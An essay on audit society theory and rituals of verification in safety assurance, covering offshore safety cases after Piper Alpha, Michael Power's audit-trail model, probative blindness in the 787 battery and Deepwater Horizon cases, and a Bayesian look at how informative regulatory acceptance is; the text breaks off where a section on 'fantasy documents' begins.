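# Audit society theory and rituals of verification in safety assurance

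## Safety cases, audits and the sociology that studies them

Audit society theory is a body of work in sociology and accounting about what happens to organizations that must keep proving to outsiders that they are well run. Researchers began with financial audits and moved on to hospitals, universities and government departments. They argue that providing this proof can become a separate activity, with its own staff and paperwork, and that outsiders may be reassured by a check that could never have found the fault they feared. Safety assurance, the work of showing that a dangerous system is safe enough to use, is an unusually hard test of these ideas because investigators can compare the paperwork with the physical evidence after an accident.

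### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* defines the term in nearly the same words and adds that the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

Suppose the operator of an offshore gas platform claims that if the gas compressors catch fire, the people in the living quarters can shelter there for an hour, long enough to reach the lifeboats. The operator argues that the wall between the compressors and the quarters will hold for an hour as long as water runs down it, and that the platform's fire pumps will supply the water. The evidence is a laboratory report on a furnace test, in which a wetted panel of the same wall survived for an hour, and an audit report, which found that the maintenance crew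 had serviced the pumps on schedule. The operator also assumes that the pumps start automatically when the detectors sense a fire.

Both reports can be accurate even if the assumption is false. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, records that the opposition MP Frank Dobson told the House of Commons that Piper Alpha's automatic fire pumps were on manual control on the night fire destroyed the platform. The computer scientist John Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, wants an assurance case's argument to be "indefeasible", meaning roughly that no further fact would overturn it. Here, the fact that the pumps were switched to manual is enough to overturn the argument.

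The furnace report is property evidence, which is evidence about what the system does or would do. The audit report is process evidence, which is evidence about how people made, managed or reviewed the system. Process evidence is valuable, since a pump that is serviced on schedule usually works. But to infer from the schedule that the pump will deliver water, a reader has to assume that the schedule is a good one, that the crew did the work they signed for and that nobody changed the settings afterwards. Property evidence has gaps too, because a furnace doesn't fully reproduce conditions on a platform and the test covers one panel rather than the whole wall, but an engineer can often measure such gaps.

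In British waters, the law requires the operator of a production platform, or the owner of another installation such as a mobile drilling rig, to write the safety case. Mike Baily, an official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996) that onshore project teams had generally managed this work with extensive use of consultants, who left once the regulator had accepted the case. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator now reviews the cases. HSE's *Safety Cases* page describes it as a partnership between HSE and OPRED, the government's environmental regulator for the offshore industry.

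Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a production platform must normally submit a safety case at least six months before operation begins, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted it. The operator must then review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and a revision that makes a material change takes effect only when the regulator accepts it. The first version of these rules, from 1992, also made it an offence to depart from an accepted case, as Baily points out, so acceptance made the operator's own commitments legally binding.

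### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Safety cases are older than the offshore regime. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces them to a run of disasters that began with the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974. Tony Barrell, then head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, recalls in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that Flixborough killed 28 workers and, with other European accidents of the 1970s, led to 1984 rules requiring onshore plants to report on their major hazards. Those rules did not apply offshore, where, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), inspectors enforced one rigid set of regulations for every installation.

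On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental, started a series of fires that destroyed it. The disaster killed 167 people. The government appointed the Scottish judge Lord Cullen to hold a public inquiry, and in November 1990 the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the report to the Commons. Wakeham said that Cullen had traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control, under senior managers who had been too easily satisfied that all was well.

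Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies before the 1988 disaster. They had also successfully prosecuted Occidental after an earlier accident in which its permit-to-work system had broken down. Such a system tells workers which equipment is out of service and which jobs may go ahead. The government's technical investigation listed possible failings in the same permit system among the elements of the 1988 disaster. This was awkward for the existing inspection system, because the prosecution had apparently not changed the way the company managed its work enough.

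Dobson said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and cited Cullen's verdict that their visits were superficial to the point of being of little use. On that view, the state had inspected too little and too badly. Wakeham replied that Cullen had not questioned inspection in its own terms and wanted the new system to concentrate on auditing operators' management. The government did some of both. Barrell reports that it promised to raise the offshore regulator's budget from £13 million to £35 million in four years, and it also changed what the regulator looked at. The industry had asked for part of this. In its final submission to the inquiry, the operators' association proposed adding audits of operators' management to the inspections, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity*. The operators may have known where the weakness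 lay, and they may also have preferred auditors to inspectors.

The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that the law should require a safety case from the operator for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The government accepted them all and made the regulations in 1992. According to Barrell, these went further than the onshore rules because an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, whereas an onshore company only had to give information. The regulator then had to decide whether the demonstration succeeded. The operator had to show that risks to people were at the lowest level "reasonably practicable". This legal test lets a company weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of removing it, but places the burden of proof on the company.

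Barrell also called the safety management system the heart of the safety case, and the current law keeps that emphasis. Two of the law's main requirements, an adequate management system and arrangements for audit, call for process evidence. Two others concern the platform more directly. The operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has assessed the risks and has suitable measures to control them. But an operator cannot directly show that it missed no hazards, so to support a claim that its list is complete, it will mostly describe how its team searched, which is also process evidence.

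### Audit, inspection, testing and certification

An audit is a check against stated criteria, made by someone who did not do the work, that ends in an opinion others rely on. People often use the word for any kind of check, but the fire pumps show how the kinds differ. An inspector looks at the pump and finds the switch on manual. A tester triggers a detector and checks whether water arrives and how fast. An auditor asks how the company makes sure that crews return pumps to automatic, reads the procedure, samples the records, interviews a few of the people who sign them, and then gives an opinion on whether the arrangements meet the criteria. Certification is a formal statement by a recognized body that a product, person or management system meets a published standard. The certifier may rely on any of the other checks, but the customer usually sees only the certificate.

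Inspection and testing mostly yield property evidence, while offshore audits yield process evidence almost by definition. The 2015 Regulations define an audit as a systematic assessment of the adequacy of the management system. The assessor may be a company employee but must be independent enough of that system to be objective. The law also provides for an independent "verifier", whose reports and reservations about safety-critical equipment the operator must consider before submitting the safety case.

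Barrell expected audits to let a company find out whether its management system worked, and correct it if it did not. He also expected them to give regulators "a clear demonstration" that companies were managing their legal duties properly. An audit can serve both purposes, but a company that cares only about the demonstration will want a different audit from one that is trying to find faults in its system.

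### The financial audit and the expectation gap

The model for these practices is the audit of company accounts. Shareholders own a company but cannot see how it is run, and the managers who spend their money also write the accounts. An auditor independent of the managers examines those accounts and signs an opinion, which in Britain states whether they give "a true and fair view". Auditors do not check every transaction. They commonly study the company's own controls first (who may approve a payment, who compares the ledger with the bank statement) and, where the controls look sound, trace only a sample of entries back to invoices and contracts. They also set a materiality threshold, a size below which errors would not normally change a reader's decisions.

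From the 1980s onward, governments, especially in Britain, extended this model to fields that had no accounts to audit in the ordinary sense. This spread led the accounting scholar Michael Power to argue that organizations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them. The offshore regime has the same structure as financial auditing. The operator writes an account of its own safety, its auditors examine its management system, and the regulator, in Wakeham's description of the plan, reviews and audits the auditors' work.

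Audits modelled on the financial audit inherited what accountants call the expectation gap, the difference between what auditors check and what the public believes they check. A clean opinion means that the auditor has reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Many readers take it to mean that the company is sound and its managers honest, and they feel cheated when the company collapses a few months later. In 1896 an English judge tried to define the limits of the auditor's duty by calling the auditor a watchdog, not a bloodhound, but the dispute continued. In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap into three causes: expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, standards that require less than auditors could reasonably do, and auditors who fall short of existing standards. The division is useful because explaining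 audits better to the public helps only with the first.

Acceptance of a safety case also has an expectation gap. Baily reports that more than 70% of offshore workers surveyed felt more confident about their safety now that every installation had to have an accepted case, but that HSE had accepted many of those cases on the basis of improvements operators had promised but not yet made. A worker who took acceptance to mean that the platform was already safe would have assumed more than HSE's assessors had established.

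### Why organizations adopt formal structures

Institutional theory, a school of organizational sociology that grew in the 1970s out of work by John Meyer, Brian Rowan and others, offers one explanation for why such arrangements spread. Organizations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders regard them as proper. A company with a safety department, a written policy and a yearly audit looks responsible to regulators, insurers and customers, while a company without them has to justify their absence, whatever its accident record. These structures may also work, but according to the theory their popularity does not prove that they do, since they would spread either way.

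For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies that the regulations covered. Nine companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. These answers give some idea of how strong the outside pressure was, and they fit the theory's account of where structures come from. Managers were generally positive about the structures' usefulness, but they expected most of the effect on safety to come later, and many found the process too bureaucratic.

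The regulator's own figures do not settle the matter either. By the end of November 1995 HSE had assessed 225 safety cases for existing installations and, according to Baily, had refused none. The Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* describes how assessors used "issue notes" to raise any problem that could affect acceptance, and operators had a chance to resolve the problem before they faced rejection. Under that procedure, both a demanding regulator and a lenient one could have refused no safety cases.

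HSE also estimated that the regime had cut the average risk to an individual by about 70%. Baily notes that the estimate used a sample of figures from the operating companies, and HSE's in-house study of risk drew its data from a limited number of the safety cases. If the cases were too optimistic, the estimate could be too. The industry's spending is more persuasive evidence, because about 80% of the estimated £2.3–2.6 billion spent on carrying out Cullen's recommendations went on hardware, which an inspector can examine directly.

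Elsewhere, the paperwork has been plainly wrong. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who reviewed the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, recalled a safety case that described the aircraft as safe "when manifestly it was not". A regulator who reads a safety case beforehand has no evidence from an accident to check it against. The recurring question in this subject is therefore when a regulator can treat an accepted document as evidence of safety, and when it is evidence only that the organization is good at producing documents.

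## How organizations change to become auditable

An organization can become skilled at producing documents without anyone intending to deceive. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), has spent three decades explaining how this happens. He first made the argument in 1994, in a pamphlet called *The Audit Explosion* and a book chapter called "The Audit Society", and developed it in his book *The Audit Society* (1999, first edition 1997).

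Audit society theory holds that outsiders demand more accountability from organizations whose work is too complex to inspect cheaply, so auditors check the organizations' own controls instead. The organizations respond by building controls and measures that auditors can check. Over time, people treat those measures as the performance itself. Critics have disputed most of these steps.

### Where the demand came from

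Power called the growth of auditing in Britain from the early 1980s an "audit explosion" and gave three causes. The first was new public management, a reform programme under which governments split public services into units with their own budgets and targets. Ministers still wanted central control, and audits let them claim to have it. The second was demand from taxpayers, patients and parents for councils, hospitals and schools to account for their results more openly. The third was quality assurance, a method from manufacturing in which a company writes down its procedures, checks that it follows them and has an outsider certify the arrangement. Regulators adopted similar ideas. According to LSE's summary of Power's research, government moved from direct to indirect control, through regulatory bodies and organizations' control of themselves.

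The offshore regime fits this account only partly, because the Piper Alpha disaster turned the regulator towards auditing operators' management. At least some of the demand for safety audits comes from accidents rather than from a fashion in government.

*There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a University of York working paper, argues that Power's history of auditing starts far too late. Power says that financial audit arose because investors could not trust managers, and that governments later copied it. But the English Exchequer was running a powerful audit by the 1170s, long before limited companies existed. In nineteenth-century towns, auditors elected by ratepayers competed for work with government-appointed district auditors and professional accountants, and as late as 1974 about a third of municipal corporations still used district or elected auditors.

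Company audits also changed over time. In the cotton companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham, each shareholder had one vote, some shareholders served as amateur auditors, and investors relied heavily on the audited accounts that local newspapers printed. By the end of the century, small shareholders had been bought out by large ones, who preferred financial controls and inside knowledge to audits. This history weakens Power's account of the origins of public auditing more than his account of what happens inside organizations once they are audited.

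Whether an audit explosion happened at all is disputed. Maltby cites a 2004 study by Christopher Hood and colleagues of public management in eight countries, which found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown. They called the thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because the effect is present in them. For example, a researcher who visits only hospitals where staff complain about auditors cannot learn how often auditors cause complaints. Power had come close to recommending this method in *Evaluating the Audit Explosion* (2003), where he wrote that the empirical challenge was to concentrate research on evidence of negative consequences.

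In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised: the focus on Britain, the sampling on the dependent variable, and the lack of a theory of how the effects persist. He offers his later model of the audit trail as an answer. The model does supply a mechanism, but it only describes how the effects could persist inside one organization. It can't show how many organizations they occur in, or whether those organizations are mostly British.

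### Checking the controls instead of the work

An inspector would need to know a lot of medicine and watch a lot of treatment to judge directly whether a hospital treats its patients well. It is cheaper to check how the hospital monitors itself, including whether it records infections, whether a committee reviews the figures, and whether anyone acts on them. Power calls this the "control of control", meaning that auditors examine an organization's monitoring system instead of its work. The same reasoning appealed offshore, where there were few inspectors, but the new regime there came with a much larger budget for the regulator, so the savings are not automatic.

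Control of control requires a system to check. Power describes the standard design of such a system as a loop of objectives, measurement, monitoring and feedback. A platform operator might set the objective that crews service every fire pump once a month. It counts the services, a manager reviews the count, and if services are late, the operator adds staff or changes the schedule. An auditor who knows little about pumps can confirm that each part of the loop exists and connects to the next. Because the loop has the same form in a bank or a school, one method of auditing could spread to almost any kind of work.

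The weakness is that the organization chooses its own objectives. If the pumps on that platform need servicing every week but the target is monthly, they will fail even when the loop runs perfectly. A company with modest targets and neat records may therefore do better in an audit than one with demanding targets and untidy records. British offshore law formally guards against this by requiring auditors to judge whether the management system, including its targets, is adequate. But to judge whether monthly servicing is adequate, the auditor needs the engineering knowledge that control of control was supposed to make unnecessary.

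Maltby's main conceptual complaint, that Power never pinned down what counts as an audit, applies here. In the 1994 chapter, Power argued that what audit practices "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. Maltby replies with the examples of a fitness company that sells an "audit" of its clients' muscles and a Scottish school project in which pupils audit their own snacks. If these count as audits, evidence for an audit society is everywhere and proves very little. Humphrey and Owen (2000) also dispute the definition in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, a critical but broadly constructive review of the 1997 book.

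Power defined "audit" loosely because a company may gain credibility from the word whatever its auditors do. But the claim that organizations reshape themselves for auditors depends on there being actual auditors. A stricter definition, which requires an independent checker and an opinion that others rely on, excludes the muscle and snack examples but includes the offshore safety audit. It also excludes many of the targets and league tables that people complain about as audit culture, which makes the thesis clearer but much narrower.

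### Building what an auditor can check

An organization is auditable when its records and controls are in a form that an auditor can check. In *Making Things Auditable* (1996), Power described a logic of auditability, and his central claim is that organizations change themselves to become auditable. Suppose that surgeons at a hospital used to discuss difficult operations in the corridor. An auditor can't sample those conversations, so the hospital sets up a monthly review with an agenda, a form and a signature. The surgeons may learn more or less from the review than they did from the corridor conversations, but either way the review has a form because the hospital needs evidence.

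In the last step of the argument, what can be checked comes to stand for performance. This doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because a reader can know that a signed form is not the same as a good operation. This substitution is most likely where readers have no other evidence of performance, so if it happens anywhere, the prevention of rare disasters is a likely place. Passengers notice when a train is late, whatever the operator records, but a badly run gas platform can operate for years without a major fire to contradict its good audits.

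Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in *In Search of the Audit Society*, looked for Power's audit society in health care, police forces and schools. They described an "audit mess", which suggests muddle rather than a single powerful system, and pointed out that many performance measures are never audited. Power took up both points in *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000). The second is awkward for him because the wish to satisfy auditors is at best an indirect reason for having a measure that nobody audits.

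Organizations may plausibly prepare for checks that might come, but defending the thesis this way makes it very hard to refute, since audited and unaudited measures would then both count in its favour. In some cases, a simpler explanation is that measurement itself changes behaviour. A head teacher may drill pupils for a test because parents read the results in a newspaper, with no auditor involved. Humphrey and Owen also question how Power relates audit to performance measurement. This matters in practice because better auditors will not repair the damage if the measure itself is causing it.

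Maltby also argues that Power leaves out the people who would benefit from an effective audit. For example, he calls the expectation gap a "political resource" because auditors can charge fees that match the public's high expectations while regulators appear to provide strong oversight. Maltby points out that investors, employees and creditors gain nothing from this arrangement, and might have limited their losses if auditors had warned them that a company was failing. They have good reason to want better audits, so it is odd to describe the public as merely taking comfort from whatever audit it gets.

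She also gives the counterexample of a Nike factory in Vietnam, which Nike paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit in 1997. The firm reported that workers there faced lethal dangers. This shows that an audit can uncover a serious hazard even when the audited company pays for it, but one case can't show how often that happens. Studies of what audits achieve are better evidence for that.

She ends her paper by accusing critics of the audit society of being doctors, academics and civil servants who dislike being accountable. It is unfair to dismiss their complaints for that reason, since people with a motive to complain can still be right. But the motive is a good reason not to rely only on what audited people say about their auditors. An engineer who calls a safety form useless may know that it is, or she may not want anyone to look at her work.

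### The audit trail model

Power also asks why organizations keep adding audits despite widespread criticism that they distort work. Institutional theory can explain why a company adopts a procedure that outsiders regard as proper, but not why an employee who despised the first version of a form ends up designing a longer one. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2021), Power looks for the explanation in the audit trail, the chain of records linking a summary claim to the first written trace of an action. An accountant can follow the trail forwards from an invoice to the published accounts, or backwards from a figure in the accounts to the invoice.

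The model labels its parts A, B and C. In A, staff produce "primary traces", such as a line in a daybook, a tick on a checklist or an answer to a questionnaire. A trace has to leave out most of what happened and follow a standard form so that it can be added to other traces. In B, the organization combines the traces into an account of its performance, which it may compress further into a score or a ranking. Researchers have studied B at length, but Power thinks A drives the process.

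C is the effect on the people who do this work. As they repeat A and B, the accounts acquire what Power calls facticity, meaning that people experience them as plain facts about the organization. Facticity has little to do with accuracy, so a misleading number can have a lot of it. Staff also develop a disposition to produce more traces.

Power describes a conflict between "push", the resistance people feel to a crude record that is supposed to represent their work, and "pull", the attraction of seeing their performance in a simple form that others accept. Academics, he suggests, know this from citation counts, which they both criticize and enjoy. When a reporting requirement is new, push is strong. Staff comply because they must, criticize the record openly and may quietly ignore it. As reporting becomes routine, they have less energy to reject it and try to make the record less bad. Eventually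 pull becomes stronger than push, and they use the method even where no rule requires it.

His own example is a university researcher who gets an email from a chief executive, thanking her for research that helped him change his company. She is pleased and thinks little more about it. Then the government requires universities to report the outside impact of their research, and her dean encourages her to write a case study around the email, although she thinks the exercise is crude. The case study gets the highest score. Colleagues start asking her for advice, and she soon starts asking users of her research to send her similar emails. Even if the government abolished impact scores, she and her university would still know how to build an audit trail and would probably build one for whatever came next.

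Organizations become auditable more quickly under some conditions than others. Staff form habits faster around traces they produce every day than around occasional ones. They resist less when a record fits the job, as with an airline pilot's checklist, where each tick both helps the pilot prepare for take-off and leaves a trace. A strong internal risk department can spread its methods through a company, but a diversity officer whose only records are attendance certificates from a yearly half-day course probably can't. Power also suggests that people who rate restaurants in their spare time will accept ratings more easily at work.

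Fear of blame is an especially strong motive for keeping records, because people who expect to be accused want more of them from the start. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made companies report on their internal financial controls. Companies and their advisers documented those controls in far more detail than the law required.

Power presents these conditions as hypotheses for others to test. The researcher with the email is a stylized character, "not entirely fictional", and he chose her story to fit the model. He also admits that people probably never lose their critical judgement as completely as the model implies. A fair test would follow the same employees for several years after a new reporting rule takes effect. If the model is right, their hostility will fall and they will start keeping records that no rule requires. A single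 survey at the end would not be enough, because the critics might have resigned by then.

### A hazard on its way into a safety case

An invented example shows what the model would mean for safety. On a gas platform, forty nozzles spray water on the wall that shields the living quarters from fire. During a routine test, an engineer notices that the three nozzles furthest from the pumps only dribble, and she suspects that rust flakes are collecting at the end of the pipe.

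She worries more that in a real fire, the sprinklers over the gas compressors would draw on the same pumps. The pressure at the far end of the pipe would then drop, and part of the wall might stay dry. If pressed, she would put the chance of this at one in five, though she wouldn't defend the figure. She expects the chance to rise as the pipes age.

She opens the hazard log, where the company lists each known hazard with its severity and likelihood, an action and a person responsible. The form has short fields and drop-down menus. She writes "blocked nozzles, water curtain", selects "major" for severity and "remote" for likelihood, because large fires are rare, and enters the action "clean nozzles and repeat test". Everything in this entry, the primary trace, is true, but it leaves out her doubt about the pressure, her expectation that things will get worse, and the connection to the sprinklers,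 which belong to another team.

The maintenance crew cleans the nozzles and repeats the test with the sprinklers off, as before. All forty nozzles spray. The supervisor attaches a signed test sheet, and the safety manager changes the entry's status to "closed", because the company's rule is that an entry closes when someone has completed the action and filed the evidence. Under this rule, completing an action counts as removing the hazard. Nobody has measured the pressure with both systems running, and nobody notices, because the entry didn't include that measurement. The status also has no expiry date, so the entry will stay closed when the rust comes back.

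Next, the safety case writers count the entries. The log contains 400 hazards, of which 360 are closed, so they report that the company has closed 90% of its identified hazards. The percentage hides which hazards are still open and how serious they are, since a loose handrail counts as much as a fault in the fire protection. It also creates bad incentives. If staff log 100 trivial hazards and close them all, the figure rises to 92% (460 out of 500), though the platform is hardly any safer. If engineers log ten new doubts that nobody can resolve quickly, the figure falls to about 88% (360 out of 410), although the company now knows more about its dangers.

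An auditor then works backwards from the 90% figure. She samples some closed entries, including the one about the nozzles, and finds a completed action, a test sheet and a signature for each. But the records begin with the log entry, and the engineer had her doubt before she wrote it, so the auditor can't discover the doubt by following the records, however carefully. She would have to ask the engineer what had worried her, or have somebody run both systems at once. Otherwise, the auditor's favourable opinion may reassure the regulator about a danger she had no way to detect.

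In Power's model, the engineer changes too. Her manager shows a chart of closed hazards at every monthly meeting, and she learns to write her doubts as actions that somebody can finish. She writes "Review the pressure calculation", which closes in a week, instead of "Measure the pressure with both systems running", which would require a shutdown and might stay open for a year. Her entries become tidy, and the manager asks her to design a similar log for dropped objects. She hasn't lied, and she may believe that the platform is getting safer as the percentage of closed hazards rises. This case is invented, so fieldwork would be needed to find out how many real engineers behave this way.

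### How accounting can strengthen a value

The example is one-sided so far because it starts from a doubt the engineer could already act on. Without a log, she might have mentioned the nozzles to a colleague over lunch and then taken a job elsewhere. The log entry gave the problem an owner and a deadline, and it got the nozzles cleaned.

Power discusses this side more in his later work than in his early work. He argues that a value such as safety or sustainability has little influence on an organization until someone turns it into routines and records. The accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood argued similarly that the cost of a patient's care was only an idea of health economists until accounting turned it into something hospital managers could act on. Even Sarbanes-Oxley, which many companies treated as a box-ticking exercise, eventually made internal controls visible as something worth caring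 about. Humphrey and Owen had already argued in 2000 that auditing could play a more positive role than Power generally allowed.

Power therefore prefers the phrase "values at risk". The record that gets people to take a value seriously can also replace it, so that they follow the procedure faithfully but lose sight of the goal, which sociologists call means–ends decoupling. This is more reasonable than the bleak position Maltby attacked in 2007, but it predicts less. A theory that allows records to either strengthen or weaken safety needs to predict when each will happen, and Power's conditions mostly concern how quickly people take to record-keeping, not whether the records do any good.

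Most of the damage came from particular choices in the hazard log's design, which a company could change. It could require the person who raised a hazard to agree before anyone closes it, record the conditions of each test next to the result, and list the serious open hazards in the safety case instead of giving a percentage. The drawbacks are that a stubborn engineer could keep an entry open for years and a regulator would have more to read. But an auditor could check all of these changes, so being auditable doesn't require a company to drop doubts from its records.

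Technology may change the balance too. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, asks how the thesis must adapt as digitization blurs the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance. His model depends on people forming habits as they produce traces, but a sensor can produce traces without anyone filling in a form. A pressure gauge at the far end of the engineer's pipe, for example, would record the pressure without anyone having to fit it into a drop-down menu. She would still learn nothing from that record about how the sprinklers would perform in a fire unless someone ran them while the gauge was recording.

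## When verification is a ritual

The auditor who sampled the nozzle entry in the hazard log would have given the same favourable opinion whether or not part of the wall stayed dry in a real fire. A ritual of verification is a check that gives legitimacy or comfort by being performed, whether or not it can detect the fault in question. People must gain confidence from the check, so a useless form that nobody relies on is a waste of time but not a ritual. Their confidence must also come from knowing that someone did the check, rather than from its ability to find the fault.

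In January 2013, two batteries failed on Boeing's new 787 airliners, and one caught fire on the ground in Boston. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, had CT-scanned every one to look for debris and wrinkles inside the cells. American investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either, as Rae and Alexander (2017) recount in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*.

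At the settings GS Yuasa used for its scanner, honest and skilled inspectors could have worked for years without seeing a wrinkle. Training or punishing them would not have helped, because somebody had to change the settings. It would have been fraud if an inspector had seen a wrinkle and signed anyway, and incompetence if a badly trained inspector had overlooked a wrinkle that the scan showed. If the scanner normally showed wrinkles but missed one at an awkward angle, a sincere check would have failed, as every method sometimes does. The inspectors did reject just under 1% of the batteries, so the inspection may have been a real test for other faults.

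### How auditors become comfortable

For *Getting Comfortable with the Numbers* (1993), the organizational researcher Brian Pentland watched financial audit teams at work and noticed how often they talked about whether they were "comfortable" with a figure. Junior auditors carried out the detailed procedures and signed the working papers. More senior colleagues then reviewed and signed the papers, and finally a partner signed the public opinion. The partner had seen few of the underlying records and relied largely on the comfort of the people below. Pentland argued that this sequence works as a ritual that turns figures outsiders have reason to distrust into figures they will accept, and that it produces a feeling as well as a conclusion.

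An auditor's feeling can be good evidence. An experienced auditor who is uneasy about a stock figure may visit the warehouse and find it half empty. But if the team would have become comfortable as soon as the file was complete, whatever was in the warehouse, the partner's comfort is evidence only that the file was complete.

Power wrote that audits can produce a "certificate of comfort". In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits* (2012), Le Coze and Dupré apply his criticism to audits of safety management in industries such as oil and chemicals. They point out that accident investigators keep finding organizational problems that nobody had described systematically beforehand. Comparing auditors with investigators is a little unfair, because investigators know which accident to explain, and Le Coze and Dupré themselves warn about hindsight.

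### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. (In law, evidence is probative if it helps to prove something.) They apply the term to individual uses of a technique, because the same technique can be informative in one case and probatively blind in another.

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, were preparing to seal a well. To test whether the cement would hold back the oil and gas, they released the pressure in the drill pipe. If the cement was sound, the pressure should have stayed at zero, but it rose on each of three attempts. The crew decided that the cause was a "bladder effect", in which pressure in the surrounding pipe squeezed the drill pipe. They repeated the test on a smaller pipe, where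 the pressure stayed low, and took this as a pass even though the drill pipe was still at high pressure. The well blew out that day and eleven people died.

The gauge had shown the danger, but a crew can't learn from a gauge if they will find a way to accept any reading. Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a good result, and they also found it in the laboratory tests of the cement. The first three tests showed that the mixture was unstable, and the companies blamed the tests. The fourth test finished only after the crew had used the cement.

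Elsewhere the analysis itself was wrong. Shortly before foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA staff put the chance of losing foam from that area at 1%. They counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated the chance at 10%.

A risk assessment can even omit a hazard that officials have already been told about. In 2009, the industry told Australian officials planning a home insulation programme that installers in New Zealand had died fitting reflective foil. The officials held risk workshops, hired consultants and produced a risk register that left out workplace safety. Two installers were later electrocuted while stapling foil.

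Rae and Alexander identify such cases in accident reports by looking for an activity that people expected to reveal something about safety but that changed no decision maker's beliefs. This criterion is too broad. If engineers already believe that a wall is sound and a demanding furnace test confirms it, their beliefs barely change, but the test was still good because the wall could have failed it.

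Rae and Alexander studied four cases, all accidents or serious incidents, so their work has the same sampling problem that critics found in Power's. They accept this limit and offer their list of causes as hypotheses. Two of the more plausible causes are a strong prior belief that the system is safe and a schedule that leaves no time to fix any problems the check might find.

### Would the result differ if the system were unsafe?

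A better criterion than changed beliefs is whether the check would have come out differently if the system had been unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{unsafe})\,P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{unsafe})\,P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{safe})\,P(\text{safe})}$$

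Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems of a certain kind are unsafe. Lenient reviewers accept 98% of the safe systems and 90% of the unsafe ones, or 882 safe and 90 unsafe systems. Of the 972 accepted, 9.3% are unsafe, so a regulator who put the risk at 10% before the review learns almost nothing from an acceptance.

Stricter reviewers accept 810 of the 900 safe systems (90%) and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones (20%), so only 2.4% of the systems they accept are unsafe. However, they also reject 90 safe systems instead of 18.

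The figure depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, so strictness alone doesn't lower it. Reviewers who reject half of all systems at random leave the risk among accepted systems at 10%. A rejection by lenient reviewers still deserves attention, because 10 of the 28 systems they reject, or 36%, are unsafe.

The same arithmetic shows how double dipping weakens strict review. Suppose the strict reviewers let a company submit an unchanged system up to three times, and each result is independent. An unsafe system then has a 49% chance of being accepted, and the share of accepted systems that are unsafe rises from 2.4% to 5.1%.

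Adding reviewers helps only if they check the evidence themselves. Three independent strict reviews would cut the figure to about 0.1%, but if the second and third reviewers trust the first, it stays at 2.4%. The review of the 787's batteries was closer to the second case. GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell in the only such test it properly documented, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Its customer Thales built a risk analysis on that conclusion, Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and representatives of the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. None of these reviews uncovered the weak assumption on which the analyses relied.

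Nobody knows what share of unsafe systems a group of reviewers accepts, because most unsafe systems never have an accident that would reveal them. A regulator could estimate this share by planting known faults in some of the documents and counting how many the reviewers miss. Even without that estimate, asking the question is useful because it makes people name the finding that would have led to a refusal.

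The test leaves out what happens before the review. Engineers may discover that an argument doesn't work when they have to set it out, and Rae and Alexander note that trying to prove formally that a design meets its requirements can expose faults in the design. Suppose the engineers find and repair half of the 100 unsafe systems while writing their documents. The lenient reviewers then accept 931 safe systems and 45 unsafe ones, so 4.6% of the accepted systems are unsafe. Almost all of the improvement came from the writing, and someone who looked only at the reviewers' decisions would miss it.

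This is a serious defence of a regulator that rarely refuses anything, such as HSE with its early offshore safety cases, but outsiders can check it. If writing the document improves the system, the company should be able to list the changes engineers made as a result. Rae and Alexander propose a similar measure for ordinary operations, namely how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or working practice.

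### Plans for events nobody can control

Some documents promise control over events that nobody knows how to control. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke called them "fantasy documents". They have no real chance of working, but they reassure organizations and the public that somebody is in charge.

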